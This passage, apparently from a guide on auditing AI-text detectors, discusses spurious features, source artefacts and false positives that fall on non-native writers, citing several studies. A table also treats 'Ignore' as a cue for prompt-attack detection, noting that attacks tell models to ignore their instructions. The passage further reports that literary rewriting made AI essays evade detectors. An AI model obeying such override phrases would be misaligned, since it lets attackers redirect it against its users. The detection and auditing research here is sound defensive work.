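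Banning formatting features would also leave many other artefacts in place. One of the COLING classifiers relied heavily on software licence boilerplate, which consists of ordinary words but probably identifies a source. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that the name of each document's source was enough to separate human from machine texts in a Russian corpus, with a perfect median AUROC of 1.0000. In such a corpus, any feature that reveals the source will look like evidence of authorship.

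Style can also depend on the assignment. Kirichenko had the same models write texts for the same tasks under differently worded instructions and scored the results in four ways. Three of the scores fell, and the fourth, from a language model used as a judge, rose. All the texts were machine-written, so these scores at least partly measure the instructions.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

A feature can have a real connection to AI writing and still be unfair to some people. Suppose a detector looks for predictable wording and flags 60% of AI texts, 2% of texts by native speakers and 20% of texts by non-native speakers. If a tenth of the human writers are non-native, the overall false positive rate is

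0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

That average hides the fact that more than half of the wrongful flags fall on a tenth of the writers.

The best-known evidence of such a gap is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 5.2% of the American essays and 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

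The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, which means that their wording was easy for a language model to predict. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.) But the two groups of writers also differed in age and assignment, so the comparison alone doesn't show that wording caused the gap.

Liang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT change the essays' word choice. Making the TOEFL essays sound more native reduced the average false positive rate to 11.8%. This is fairly strong evidence that wording mattered, because we would normally expect ChatGPT's edits to raise the AI scores. Simplifying the American essays raised their rate to 56.7%, but this is weaker evidence, since ChatGPT's own style could have caused the increase. The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, already an old model.

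More recent results are mixed. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the same English essays and on Czech ones.

| Essays | Detector | Non-native flagged | Native flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL and eighth grade | Average of seven detectors, 2023 | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| English: the same essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
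| Czech: learners and schoolchildren | Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Czech: proficient learners and pupils aged 16 to 18 | Plagramme | 0% | 3.5% |

The gap in English is smaller but still large. Perplexity doesn't appear to explain it, since the detector's scores barely correlated with log perplexity. The essays have also been public since 2023, so a newer detector may have been trained on them.

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in Czech. The learners' essays were less predictable than the schoolchildren's, apparently because mistakes in a language with many word endings outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary. But they tested Plagramme on at most 100 essays per group, and only 29 in each advanced group, too few to rule out a difference of several points.

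Formatting distorted a fairness test of one of the detectors the researchers trained themselves. The detector wrongly flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's, which looked like bias against non-native writers. But the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which prevent a line break between two words. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for the children rose to 57.6%, higher than for the learners.

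Comparing two versions of the same manuscript avoids differences between groups of writers. *Style as a Confound* compares manuscripts by non-native authors before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered the share that MAGE's detector flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%. The size of these changes varies between the paper's tables, but the direction does not. More polished English can therefore make authors more or less likely to be wrongly flagged, depending on the detector. The study applied the same threshold to all 13 detectors, so the rates themselves may reflect that choice more than the detectors.

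There is less evidence on other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes only anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. It also relays Turnitin's claim about its own detector that a significant gap between native and non-native writers appeared only on texts under 300 words. *BAID* (2025) assembles texts for comparing error rates by race, gender, disability, age, dialect and English-learner status. An auditor can use such data to check whether removing a suspected feature from human texts reduces the false positive rate more for some groups than others.

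### What to record for each feature

An auditor can make the decision easier to review by answering the same four questions about every feature the detector relies on. The table gives the answers for three example features.

| Question | Double colon after a bold header | Predictable wording | "Ignore" in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does it go with the label? | A habit of GPT-4o or the prompt that generated the reviews | Language models tend to choose likely words | Many attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions |
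| Where should the link break? | Other prompts, models or review forms | Simple human prose, or AI text in a literary style | Questions about security or programming |
| Who bears the false positives? | Reviewers who use similar formatting | Possibly some non-native writers of English | Security trainers and programmers |
| What accuracy is lost without it? | Probably little on the peer-review benchmark | Probably a lot for detectors based on perplexity | The detector may miss attacks that depend on the word |

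The auditor can turn the second question into a prediction and test it. For example, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite 31 of its own admission essays in literary language. The highest detection rate among the seven detectors fell from 100% to 13%, so the link between AI writing and predictable wording was easy to break.

To answer the last question, the auditor can remove the feature from all the training texts, retrain the detector and measure the share of AI texts it catches at the same false positive rate. The comparison should include shifted data. Suppose the share falls from 98% to 90% on familiar reviews but rises from 60% to 70% on reviews from new models. Then the feature was probably helping only within the original corpus, and removing it is an improvement. If the share falls on both sets of reviews, the feature carried information that transfers, and whoever deploys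 the detector has to decide whether catching those extra texts justifies the wrongful flags.

Editing the feature out of the test texts avoids retraining but can overstate the loss of accuracy, because a retrained detector might recover some of it from other evidence.
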